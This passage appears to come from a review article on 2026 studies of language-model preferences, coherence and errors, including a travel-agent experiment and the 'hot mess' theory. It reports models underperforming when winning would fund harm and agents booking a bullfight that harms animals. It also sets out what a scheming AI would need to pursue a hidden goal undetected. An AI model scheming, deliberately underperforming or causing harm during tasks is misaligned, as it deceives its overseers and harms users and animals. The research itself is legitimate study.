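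Some of those mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When one attribute clearly dominated, the named reason was wrong in only 11% of cases. Freedman and Toni also removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases of mismatch. Removing the attribute inferred from behavior changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the one the model had named. The stated reason therefore had some connection to the choice, but a weaker one than the inferred attribute had. Morris and colleagues similarly found that people know a good deal about how they choose homes, though the measures are too different to tell whether people or models do better.

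### Prizes that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models work harder for outcomes they rank far above others. The researchers first worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and could use the rankings to predict 94% of the choices they had held out. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other AI models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

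| What changed in the prompt | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort, against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did not do detectably better work when it would lead to an outcome they preferred, such as saving 1,000 lives, than when nothing was at stake. They could have done better, because urging them to try harder improved their work. The prize did sometimes affect them, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

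The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced systems. Still, their result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a consistent ranking as a set of goals. If a person said they would do anything to save 1,000 lives, but wrote the same essay whether or not those lives depended on it, we would expect them to explain why.

### An agent that books bullfights

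A model with tools can act as well as write. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models search for and buy tickets from a simulated catalog. In one scenario, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight, flamenco and a cathedral tour. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two did so 19% of the time.

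Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request. An agent that considered only the request would choose it almost every time, so these scores don't show that the models gave no weight to animals. The researchers also didn't ask the same models what they thought about bullfighting, so the experiment measured the models' conduct but not whether it differed from their stated views.

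When the agent was told it worked for a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, even though the instructions didn't mention bullfights or any other activity.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Preferences are only part of what makes behavior coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that as minds become more intelligent, their behavior becomes harder to explain by a single goal. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked various animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. The rankings may reflect how people see intelligent beings more than how such beings act.

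Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein coauthored, tested the idea on AI models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance/error

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes and asks two systems to place the order, four times each:

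| | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 108, 109, 111, 112 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 2% |
| System B | 88, 90, 110, 116 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 99% |

System A behaves as if its target were 110, which is consistent with pursuing the wrong goal. System B has roughly the right target but keeps missing it.

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system improves. If bias² falls from 100 to 4 and variance from 100 to 16, the error drops from 200 to 20, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

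Hägele and colleagues measured this on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was also true among attempts at the same question, so it isn't only because harder questions take longer. The longer attempts at a question were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

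Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller versions, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

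Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, but their evidence doesn't go that far. The main tests had right answers and, in their view, well-specified objectives, so a model had little chance to show a goal of its own. They themselves worry that bias would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Variance is also easier to fix than bias, because averaging ten independent answers cuts variance to a tenth but leaves bias unchanged. An agent can't average irreversible purchases, but it can check its plan several times before buying.

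### Why both findings can be true

More capable models have more consistent preferences, but their errors on hard tasks don't become more coherent. These results don't conflict, because a model can have consistent preferences without making consistent errors. For example, it could always choose tasks about metaphors over tasks about Roman numerals and still make different mistakes in each long program it writes.

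The tests also differ in length. Choosing between two tasks takes one step, while the scatter that Hägele and colleagues found builds up over many steps. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers to estimate each preference, which hides much of the variation between answers.

A scheming system would need both kinds of consistency: a stable long-term goal and the ability to pursue it through thousands of steps without giving itself away. The preference studies are weak evidence for the first, since a system can like crossword clues without having any long-term goal. The error studies cast some doubt on the second, but the leading models they tested came out in 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

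### How far the human parallel goes

Like people, models give reasons for their choices that are only partly right, and their answers to abstract questions imperfectly predict what they choose in a particular case. Context also affects the choices of both. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than usefulness, a shift in the same direction as in people.

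The parallel between people and models is weakest on cost. For people, a real payment differs from an imagined one because it leaves them with less money. A model has no money of its own and usually doesn't remember what it chose the day before. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' conduct in games with predictions based on the preferences they had expressed beforehand. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff, perhaps because the money is only a number in the prompt.

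Models also learned from human writing, which contains both what people profess and what they do. A model that condemns cruelty in an essay and then books tickets to a bullfight may be reproducing two kinds of text, without any motive to look good. Brazilek and colleagues found some support for this: models avoided an activity more when a larger share of public discussion of it concerned animal welfare. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Someone with a principled objection to keeping marine animals captive would avoid both. The correlation is uncertain, though, because it is based on only 13 scenarios.

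This also means that similar gaps in people and models aren't independent evidence about minds in general. But researchers can assign models a creed at random and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with people. Two of these studies came close to doing this, with opposite results. The travel company's values changed what the agents bought. But when Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as instructions, the model's choices often matched that ranking less well than before.

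One possible reason is that a model can apply a few clear values more easily than a ranking of 16, much as people keep a definite rule better than a vague one. Another is that the travel agents were obeying an employer. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents either one value or 16, presenting the values as either the agent's own or the company's, and comparing what the agents buy.
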